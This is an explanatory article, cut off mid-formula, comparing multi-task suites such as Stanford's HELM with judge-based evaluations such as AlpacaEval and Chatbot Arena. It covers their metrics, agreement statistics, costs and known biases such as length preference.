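# Two ways to evaluate general-purpose language models: suites of many tasks and metrics, and automated judging against a reference model

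## What the two kinds of evaluation are, and how they are compared

A general-purpose language model takes in text and writes text in reply. People use the same model to answer questions, summarise reports, write code and draft letters. Companies that build these models and developers who put them into products regularly have to decide which of two models is better, and they rely mostly on two methods. The first runs every model through many tasks with correct answers written in advance. The second gives the same request to the new model and a fixed comparison model, then uses a third model to choose the better answer.

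### Why a general-purpose model is hard to score

A spam filter can be evaluated by counting its mistakes because it has only one job, unlike a general-purpose language model. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee) describes general-purpose models as text interfaces with a vast range of uses, and in each use people want several things at once, such as accuracy, fairness and speed. Priorities also vary by use, so speed may matter more in a phone app than elsewhere. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) concludes that no evaluation can cover every use or every desirable property, and that an evaluation should therefore list what it leaves out.

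Many requests also have no single right answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) separates closed-ended tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, from open-ended ones, such as following a user's instruction. Closed-ended tasks are straightforward to score, but scoring an open-ended task would require a collection of stored answers that covers everything a good reply might contain, which is very hard to assemble.

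### Marking answers against a key

For example, a closed-ended question might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis: (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen or (D) helium. The *answer key*, the stored correct or acceptable answers to a question, contains "B". A short program compares the model's reply with the key and marks it correct if they match.

A *scenario* is a testable use of a model, made up of a task in a given domain and language and a list of such questions. A *metric* is something the evaluator measures about the answers. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in its answers gets about 80% of them right. Robustness is whether the answers stay correct when, say, the question contains typing errors. Cost is also a metric.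 A *multi-scenario suite* runs every model on many scenarios under the same conditions, often with several metrics. The fullest example is Stanford's HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models.

A suite produces many scores per model, but a developer may want a single ranking. One common summary is the *mean win rate*, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. If a model beats all four other models in one scenario and two of them in another, its mean win rate is 0.75. These wins come from comparing the models' scores, not from judging their answers against each other.

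### Asking a judge which answer is better

Suppose an open-ended item is "Write a short, friendly note asking a neighbour to keep their dog quiet at night." The model being evaluated and a *reference model*, or baseline, each write a note. The reference model stays the same for every model under evaluation. A *judge*, a language model used to grade or compare other models' answers, reads both notes and returns a probability, perhaps 0.7, that the evaluated model's note is better.

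The *win rate* is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions. With *x* for an instruction, *z* for an answer, *m* for the evaluated model, *b* for the baseline and *f* for the judge's probability, Dubois and colleagues write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 on three instructions would give a win rate of about 67%. A model that the judge rates equal to the baseline scores 50%. AlpacaEval, the best-known evaluation of this kind, averages over 805 instructions. Because judges tend to favour long answers, it also has a *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

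### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

The judge is a cheap substitute for a person, so researchers need a record of human preferences to check it against. They most often use Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026.

A visitor types any request and receives answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose comparisons over marks out of ten because a large crowd of strangers would not share a grading scale. They turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength ξ such that

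$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

and picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. On the chess-style scale that arenas usually publish, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 points means that the higher model should win about 64% of the votes.

Arena is an appealing yardstick partly because of its size. In June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes. Its requests also come from real users and keep changing, which makes the test hard for models to saturate. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because it is the largest public human evaluation but probably a biased one. It is too expensive to use routinely during model development, so a judge that imitates it would be valuable.

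Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, to judge a random sample of battles again, using a search engine to verify facts. Visitors and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other in 90% of cases for one pair and 79% for the other. The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

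The main weakness of this yardstick is that style may sway visitors' votes. An expert needed three to five minutes per comparison, whereas any visitor can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by the group that then ran the site, added differences in length and formatting to the rating formula to separate their effect from the models' strength. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025.

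It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A long answer may be long because it is complete, and LMSYS acknowledged that observational data cannot separate the effect of length from that of completeness. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ran a broader version of the analysis on 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and wording moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new order tracked capability any better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

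The results also depend on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose requests may differ greatly from those in a specialised business.

### Validity and reliability

*Validity* is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea from psychological testing to language model benchmarks. Validity is hard to establish for abilities such as "reasoning", which social scientists call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that anyone can measure a person's height directly, but an evaluator can only infer a model's reasoning ability from its answers to particular questions.

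*Reliability* is whether a score or ranking stays the same when someone repeats the measurement with other questions, judges or settings.

A score can have either property without the other. If a developer scores a model's arithmetic by the average length of its answers, the score will barely change from one run to the next, so it is reliable, but it does not measure arithmetic. If the developer instead sets ten randomly chosen sums, the test measures the right thing, but a model that can solve 70% of all such sums will often get six or eight right by chance. The standard deviation of the score is about 14 percentage points, which is easily enough to put the worse of two models ahead. Using a thousand sums would cut it to about 1.4 points, whereas averaging the length of more answers would still not measure arithmetic.

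Human verdicts can also be unreliable because people become harder to satisfy over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. These steady preferences are reassuring for rankings built on comparisons, but the rise in "both are bad" votes is a reason to distrust changes over time in how many answers people find acceptable.

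### Measuring agreement between raters

To check a judge, a researcher can count how often it picks the same answer as a person. The raw percentage can flatter them both, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Two people tossing fair coins agree half the time, to take the simplest case in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. *Cohen's kappa* removes the part that chance alone would give:

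$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. In the expert check on Arena, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo beat Meta's much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles according to visitors and in 89.4% according to the first expert. Leaving ties aside, two raters who voted independently at those rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. Actual agreement was 72.8%, so kappa is about −0.07. The highest kappa in the four comparisons between visitors and experts was 0.42, for battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

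When one model nearly always wins, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if visitors don't vote at random. The two experts' kappa with each other on the GPT-3.5 Turbo battles, calculated the same way, is only 0.16. But agreement of 73% to 83% on such lopsided pairs is weak evidence that votes can separate two models of similar quality.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

A developer usually cares more about the order of the models than about single verdicts. A *rank correlation* expresses how far two rankings of the same models agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. The usual one is *Spearman's rho*. For *n* models without ties, let $d_i$ be the difference between model *i*'s positions in the two rankings. Then

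$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

An alternative, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of all pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders.

Both numbers depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose two rankings of ten models are identical except that the models ranked 1 and 2 swap places, as do 3 and 4, and so on through 9 and 10. Every model moves by one place, so each adds 1 to the sum of squared differences.

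| Models compared | Sum of squared differences | n(n² − 1) | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 990 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Top four | 4 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top two | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Over all ten models, the two rankings correlate strongly (rho = 0.94), mostly because both put the strong models above the weak ones. But they order the top two models differently, so someone choosing between those two would pick a different model depending on which ranking they used. This disagreement can't be seen from rho alone.

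Real rankings show a similar pattern. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, ranks 12 models once on its benchmark and once on real changes. The two rankings have a rho of 0.92 and the same top five models. But Anthropic's Sonnet is second in one and fifth in the other, because the models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes have nearly equal scores.

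The correlation between two benchmarks can be positive or negative depending on which models are compared. *BenchScope* (2026) compares results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with results on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Across models of widely different sizes, the correlation is about +0.5, since larger models generally do better on both. Within a selected group of 188 models with a different mix of sizes, it is −0.64.

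## How a suite of many tasks and metrics works

Until late 2022, developers often could not use published results to compare two language models, because the models' makers had used different tests. For example, the papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. Liang and colleagues searched the literature on the 30 models they planned to evaluate and found that, on average, researchers had tested each model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. They then ran the models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

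### Choosing what to test

Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of datasets, usually with accuracy as the only metric. HELM instead first sets out what people might want to test, then selects part of that range and lists what it leaves out.

A scenario's domain covers the kind of text, the people who wrote it or appear in it, and the period it comes from. One possible scenario is answering questions about English clinical notes that doctors write today. Another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt.

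*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* drew its list of tasks from the subject areas of ACL 2022, a large conference on natural language processing. It kept the tasks that users encounter directly and that a text-only English model could attempt, then added a category for miscellaneous text classification.

| Task | Core scenarios | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without the source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Answer questions about web searches, stories, conversations, common sense, science and exam subjects |
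| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | Decide whether a passage answers a search query |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Summarise a news article |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Decide whether a comment on a news site is toxic |
| Miscellaneous classification | RAFT | Do 11 practical sorting jobs, such as routing bank customers' queries |

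The team tried to cover tasks and domains separately because covering every combination would have been impractical. They acknowledged that this could hide important interactions between the two, such as how well a model detects toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups.

They chose the metrics in a similar way. They collected 32 desirable properties, such as accuracy and emotional intelligence, from AI conferences' calls for papers, then kept those that an outsider could measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone. This ruled out interpretability, which requires access to the model's internals, and trustworthiness, which depends on the social setting. That left accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. These seven were feasible to measure across many models, but other properties may matter more to a given developer.

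Another 26 scenarios, bringing the total to 42, test particular skills and risks: command of English, knowledge, reasoning, reproduction of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity.

### From a question to a prompt

One question in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, asks what the body's ability to maintain its normal state is called. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the correct answer is homeostasis.

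*Adaptation* turns this question into a prompt for the language model. HELM's software takes five other questions from the same scenario, writes out each with its correct answer, and adds the test question at the end with the answer left blank. The model continues the text, ideally with the letter of the right option. The software sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so the model picks its most likely continuation. It also records the probability the model assigned to that continuation.

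The worked examples mattered a great deal in 2022 because few of the 30 models had been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The others continued whatever text they received, and the examples indicated what kind of continuation was wanted.

Liang and colleagues chose plain, generic prompts. They accepted that a more elaborate method, such as asking a model to reason step by step, could produce higher scores and even different conclusions. Scores also change with the format of the prompt, so each score reflects both the model and how it was prompted.

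### How HELM computes the seven metrics

Accuracy refers to whichever score is standard for a scenario. For classification, it is the share of answers that match the key exactly. For short written answers, it is usually F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that are in the model's answer. If the key is "the Eiffel Tower" and the model writes "It is the Eiffel Tower", those shares are 3/5 and 3/3, so F1 is 0.75. Summaries get a ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Retrieval scores depend on how high the model ranks the relevant passages.

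For calibration, the software sorts the answers by the model's confidence and divides them into ten groups of equal size. In each group it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group *k* and $n$ is the total. If a model is 90% confident on average in one group but right only 70% of the time, that group adds 0.02 to the error. HELM also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers the model is most confident in. A model can score well on this measure even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. The measure is useful to a developer who wants to pass uncertain cases to a person.

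To measure robustness, the software makes altered copies of each question, with common misspellings or changed capitalisation, for example. It then counts only the model's worst result on each question:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{t}\ \text{score}\big(t(x_i)\big)$$

where $t(x_i)$ is one version of question $x_i$. A model that answers the original correctly but stumbles on one misspelt copy gets nothing for that question. Two scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB, also have sets of edited questions in which a small change reverses the correct answer. These catch models that ignore the change.

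HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case calculation but different edits. The software rewrites Standard American English with features of African American English, or swaps words that indicate the race or gender of the people in the text. When a dataset records which group a text comes from or refers to, HELM also compares accuracy between groups.

Bias, in HELM's usage, concerns what a model writes, whether or not the answer is correct. The software counts words associated with different groups and measures how far the shares are from equal. If a model's output contains five male words and two female words, the score for gender representation is

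$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\tfrac{5}{7}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| + \left|\tfrac{2}{7}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right) \approx 0.214$$

An even split would give 0. A related score counts how often each of these words occurs with terms such as "mathematician". Liang and colleagues concede that word counts like these are brittle.

In the original HELM, the toxicity score is the share of a model's outputs that Perspective API, an automatic classifier, flags as toxic. The team preferred Perspective API to newer classifiers because other researchers had already documented its weaknesses. HELM therefore already relied on another model for one of its metrics, although as a classifier and not as a judge in the sense used here.

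HELM measures the efficiency of both training and use. When a developer has not published the energy used in training, HELM estimates it by multiplying the number of chips, their average power draw, the training time and a factor of 1.1 for cooling and other losses. Response times depend partly on how busy the provider's servers are, so HELM reports one runtime with that noise removed and another that estimates how fast the model would run on standard hardware. The second is available only for models with a published architecture.

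HELM measures 98 of the 112 possible pairs of its 16 core scenarios and seven metrics. Four multiple-choice scenarios lack bias and toxicity scores because the model writes no text to examine. The two summarisation scenarios lack calibration, robustness and fairness scores, partly because it is hard to know how a good summary should change when the article does.

### Combining the scores

The accuracy scores of two scenarios may be in different units. An F1 of 0.6 on questions about stories and a ROUGE score of 0.15 on news summaries can't be averaged in any obvious way. HELM gets round this by using only the order of the models within each scenario. With *N* models and a set *S* of scenarios, the mean win rate of model *m* is

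$$\text{MWR}(m) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \mathbf{1}\big[a_s(m) > a_s(m')\big]$$

where $a_s(m)$ is the model's score on scenario *s*, and the bracket counts 1 if *m* has the better score and 0 otherwise. The same calculation works for robustness or fairness, so a model can have a high mean win rate on one metric and a lower one on another.

### What a full run costs

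A run in HELM is a test of one model on one scenario, and the 2022 evaluation included 4,939 runs. They used 17.4 million queries containing 12.2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Using the commercial models cost $38,001 in API fees, which providers charge for access over the internet. Running the downloadable models took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs).

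The cost of running the suite varied widely by model. It was $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo, $9,337 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and $169 for ada, OpenAI's smallest model. Evaluating BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 4,200 GPU hours. Information retrieval was especially expensive because the model had to read each candidate passage in a separate query.

Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, later added a way to ask fewer questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

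$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \theta}}$$

This has the same form as the formula behind Arena's ratings, with a question in place of the opposing model. The researchers estimated the difficulties from the answers of 183 models to more than 78,000 questions. The software can then choose the most informative questions for a new model, which are neither far too easy nor far too hard for it. In a demonstration with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CivilComments, choosing questions this way brought the ability estimates over the first 200 questions closer to the full-dataset estimate than choosing them at random did.

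### What the 2022 results showed

Developers have long since replaced the 30 models, but the results still illustrate what an overall score can hide. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second for accuracy and fairness.

TNLG v2 was also third for accuracy, at 72.6%, on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts. Its score fell to 38.9% when the team tested it on several versions of each question, with changes such as typing errors, and counted only the worst result. Accuracy alone would not show this drop, which would matter to a developer building a product for people who type quickly on their phones.

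A large drop from ordinary to worst-case accuracy needs careful interpretation, because worst-case scoring penalizes guessing. A model that guesses separately on two versions of a true-or-false question gets both right only a quarter of the time. Meta's OPT (175B) was at chance level on CivilComments, with about 51% accuracy both on comments that mention Black people and on those that mention white people. Its robust (worst-case) accuracy was 24.3% on the comments about white people but 8.8% on those about Black people. Guessing might explain much of the drop, but it would not by itself explain the difference between the groups, which does not appear in the ordinary accuracy scores.

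An average over tasks can also hide a failure. RAFT combines 11 text classification tasks, and text-davinci-002 did consistently well on all but one, screening papers for a systematic review. It scored 40.8% on that task, while several other models, including Tsinghua University's GLM (130B), all scored 97.5%. I would not take this as proof that GLM was good at screening papers, because the models with identical scores may all have given the most common label every time. Still, anyone planning to use text-davinci-002 for screening had good reason to check its answers first.

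Two models with similar averages can also have different strengths. TNLG v2 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model were similarly accurate on most scenarios. But TNLG v2, which was ten times larger, was much better at recalling facts without a source text. It scored 38.5% on NaturalQuestions and 34.3% on WikiFact, a set of facts to complete, while Anthropic's model scored 28.7% and 22.3%.

The link between accuracy and bias was more troubling on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "Unknown". The three most accurate models on BBQ were text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). They were also the only models whose errors on the ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices, while all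 the others leaned the opposite way. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, especially when two of them got fewer than half the questions right, but the finding shows why picking the most accurate model can be a poor way to pick an unbiased one.

Liang and colleagues found, however, that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by scenario, with more accurate models being better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. The case for measuring robustness and fairness separately therefore rests mainly on exceptions like TNLG v2, which are rare but could cause serious problems for a developer who runs into one.

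### What HELM left out

The 2022 paper has a chapter on what HELM lacks. HELM tested only English and included no question answering in neglected English dialects. The team found few or no datasets for large parts of their taxonomy of scenarios, such as text by elderly speakers. They had no metric for trustworthiness and did not test conversations. They also could not access some prominent models, including Google's PaLM.

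A more basic gap concerns the training data. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score partly reflects memory. The team collected what evidence they could find but said they had a limited understanding of how many models this affected, or how badly.

### HELM Lite: fewer metrics, new subjects

A year later the group released a smaller suite. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues describe the original as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They removed the altered questions for robustness and fairness because those scores had closely tracked accuracy. They dropped calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer models, and information retrieval because of its cost. They also used one random choice of worked examples per scenario instead of three. They expected this to make individual results noisier but hoped the totals would remain stable.

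The savings made room for medical licensing questions (MedQA), legal interpretation (LegalBench) and translation into English (WMT14). These joined story questions, web-search questions, science questions, exam subjects and two sets of mathematics problems. The suite had ten scenarios, counting both versions of NaturalQuestions, with at most 1,000 questions in each, and it did not use a judge.

By then many models were chat assistants. When asked for a short answer in a fixed format, they tended to add explanations, and the scoring program could mark a correct answer wrong. The team added an instruction telling some of these models to copy the format of the examples, but it did not always work. GPT-4 finished first, while the newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse, which the team attributed to weaker instruction following. They defended the strict scoring by arguing that format matters when another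 program has to read the answer. It matters much less when a person reads it, so a developer of a chat product should give GPT-4 Turbo's lower score less weight.

### HELM Capabilities: harder tasks and some judges

HELM Capabilities, the general leaderboard that Stanford CRFM released in March 2025, has five scenarios. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. WildBench contains real users' requests, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems. For the multiple-choice questions, the model now gets no worked examples and reasons in writing before it answers.

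Judges score answers on WildBench and Omni-MATH, but in different ways. On WildBench, three language models grade each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist written for that request. The software averages the grades and rescales them so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. This scoring uses no reference model, unlike AlpacaEval. On Omni-MATH, the judges only decide whether the model's final answer is equivalent to the one in the answer key. This helps because a correct mathematical answer can be written in many ways.

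The group used three judges because a single one might favour models similar to itself and sometimes fails to return a usable verdict. Averaging across judges reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Two of the WildBench judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, also appear on the leaderboard, so they graded their own answers. The group replaced the original Omni-MATH judging prompt after human checks showed that it led judges to hallucinate when a wrong answer was very long.

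HELM Capabilities also ranks models by their mean score instead of their mean win rate. Stanford CRFM gave two reasons: a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the table, and tiny differences in score can reverse the order within a scenario. An invented example with three models shows how the two methods can rank models differently.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate | Mean score |
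|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Model A leads on mean win rate because it beats B by one point on each of the first two scenarios, although B is far better on the third. If B gained 0.02 on both of those scenarios, its mean win rate would rise to 1 and A's would fall to 0.50. B's mean score would rise only from 0.73 to 0.74.

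The mean score has its own weakness, because it is unclear what an average of different metrics means. Liang and colleagues had made this point when they kept the mean win rate for HELM Lite. Rescaling puts all five scores between 0 and 1, but one extra point from the WildBench judges now counts as much as 11 percentage points on GPQA, and a developer has no particular reason to value those equally.

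| | HELM (2022) | HELM Lite (2023) | HELM Capabilities (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 16 core, 26 targeted | 10 | 5 |
| What is measured | Seven metrics | Accuracy | Accuracy and judges' grades |
| Multiple-choice prompt | Five worked examples | Five worked examples | No examples, written reasoning |
| Overall ranking | Mean win rate | Mean win rate | Mean score |
| Scenarios with a judge | None | None | WildBench, Omni-MATH |

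### Choosing a model from the table

Scores on individual scenarios are usually more useful than the overall ranking. When HELM Capabilities appeared, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with a mean score of 0.679, mainly because of its result on Omni-MATH. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and DeepSeek v3 was best on WildBench. Writer's Palmyra-X-004 was best on IFEval, though it tied for ninth overall. A developer who needed a model to follow formatting rules strictly would have missed it by looking only at the top three overall.

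Small gaps between the top models are a poor basis for choosing one. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.005, and a change of 2.5 percentage points on one of the five scenarios could have erased that lead. GPQA has 448 questions, so for a model that gets about 60% right, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

A developer cannot safely combine scores from different leaderboards. Stanford CRFM compared published MMLU-Pro results and found that Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.553 on HELM, 0.514 on the OpenLLM leaderboard, and both 0.716 and 0.581 on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Those differences are larger than the gaps between many of the models. Comparing scores from the same table is much safer.

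More specialised suites can help when they match the intended use. *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks, one of which relies on a judge. Stanford CRFM produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first, so it is worth checking who took part. The ranking on HELM Long Context, which tests the handling of very long inputs, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the HELM Capabilities ranking, so the general table was already a fair guide. But Palmyra X5, the best model at finding one of several identical requests in a long conversation, was fourth overall, and it scored only 0.256 on that task.

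A developer can also read the individual prompts and responses behind the scores. HELM's software, which is now in maintenance mode, has a web interface for this, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Reading twenty wrong answers in the most relevant scenario can show whether a model lacked the knowledge or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Someone has to run the model on the developer's own requests, with the developer's own prompts, to find out how it handles them.

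## How a model judge scores answers against a reference model

AlpacaEval's instructions include "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" and "What are some toys I can buy my kids for imaginative play?" These have no answer key, so a model's score depends entirely on whether the judge prefers its answers to the reference model's.

### Where AlpacaEval came from

To improve a model's ability to follow instructions, developers often show people two answers to the same instruction, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. Collecting those choices is slow and expensive. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with language models, which cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of human annotators.

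They also needed a quick way to test the models they trained. They compared each one with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was well studied and about as good as their own models. Because they used the same reference model each time, they could put all the win rates in one table.

AlpacaEval's test instructions are meant to resemble the requests that visitors typed into Alpaca's public demo. Privacy concerns prevented publication of the original requests, so AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. According to the project's README, on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), win rates on these instructions closely tracked those on the demo requests, with an R² of 0.97. But the demo's visitors were trying out a weak model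 in 2023, and the instructions may not represent advanced uses of stronger models, according to the README.

AlpacaEval turned this test into a separate tool. AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated annotators, with different prompts and models, to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. That inconsistency is unhelpful for comparing models, so AlpacaEval uses a single judge with fixed settings. It also allows answers of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 300 in AlpacaFarm.

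### From 805 answers to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0, which appeared in January 2024, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. A run has five steps:

1. The evaluated model answers all 805 instructions. The software already has the reference model's answers on file.
2. For each instruction, the software puts the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. The instruction's text determines the random choice, so the order is the same in every run.
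3. The judge reads the instruction and both answers, then replies with a single token that labels the better answer.
4. The software reads the probability that the judge assigned to each label and works out which label belonged to the evaluated model.
5. The software averages the evaluated model's probabilities over all the instructions. This average, as a percentage, is the win rate.

Averaging the judge's probabilities keeps information that counting wins would lose. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.55 on one instruction and 0.95 on another, the average is 75%, whereas a count would record two equal wins. The first version of AlpacaEval did count whole wins, with text-davinci-003 as the reference model. GPT-4 won 95.3% of the time, which left little room to measure better models.

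The README includes a comparison of two answers to "How did US states get their names?", one by GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, and one by GPT-4. A version of the judge that also explains its choice preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer because it had more detail, bold headings and a wider range of examples. It described GPT-4's answer as accurate but less comprehensive. The answers gave different meanings for "Alabama", "thicket clearers" in one and "plant gatherers" in the other, but the judge's explanation did not mention this.

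A model scores exactly 50% against itself, because the software gives half a win to each of two identical answers. If the evaluated model *m* and the reference model *b* swap places, each probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$, so

$$\text{winrate}(b,m) = 100 - \text{winrate}(m,b)$$

A model with a win rate of 30% against the reference model therefore loses to it by 30 to 70.

The software also reports a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 805 preferences divided by the square root of 805. On the first version's leaderboard, Guanaco-65B had a win rate of 71.8% and Vicuna-13B had 70.4%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 1.4-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Guanaco was better. The standard error does not measure any consistent bias in the judge.

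### What a run costs

According to the README, a run costs less than $10 in OpenAI fees and takes less than three minutes. The developer also has to generate the new model's 805 answers. For every 1,000 comparisons, human annotators cost the project $300 and took about ten hours, while the original GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took about 24 minutes. The newer judge is cheaper because GPT-4 Turbo has lower prices and writes only one token per comparison.

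Judging has since become even cheaper. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) present *JudgeArena*, an open-source tool that runs several evaluations of this kind with a judge the user chooses. With AlpacaEval's judging prompt and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano model as the judge, they paid $0.38 per 1,000 comparisons, or about 31 cents for AlpacaEval's full set of instructions.

The tool was built partly because companies retire closed models such as GPT-4o, and nobody can then repeat evaluations that used them as judges. A developer can switch to another judge, but the new scores aren't comparable with those on the old leaderboard.

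### Removing the effect of length

A developer can raise a model's win rate by making the model write longer answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues (2024) first fit a formula that predicts the judge's preferences from the models, the lengths of their answers and the instruction. They then use the formula to predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

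The formula is a logistic regression. It adds up three terms and converts the total *t* into a probability with the function logistic(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 50% when *t* is zero and higher when *t* is positive:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

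The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the reference model. It is negative if the judge would usually prefer the reference model's answers at equal length.

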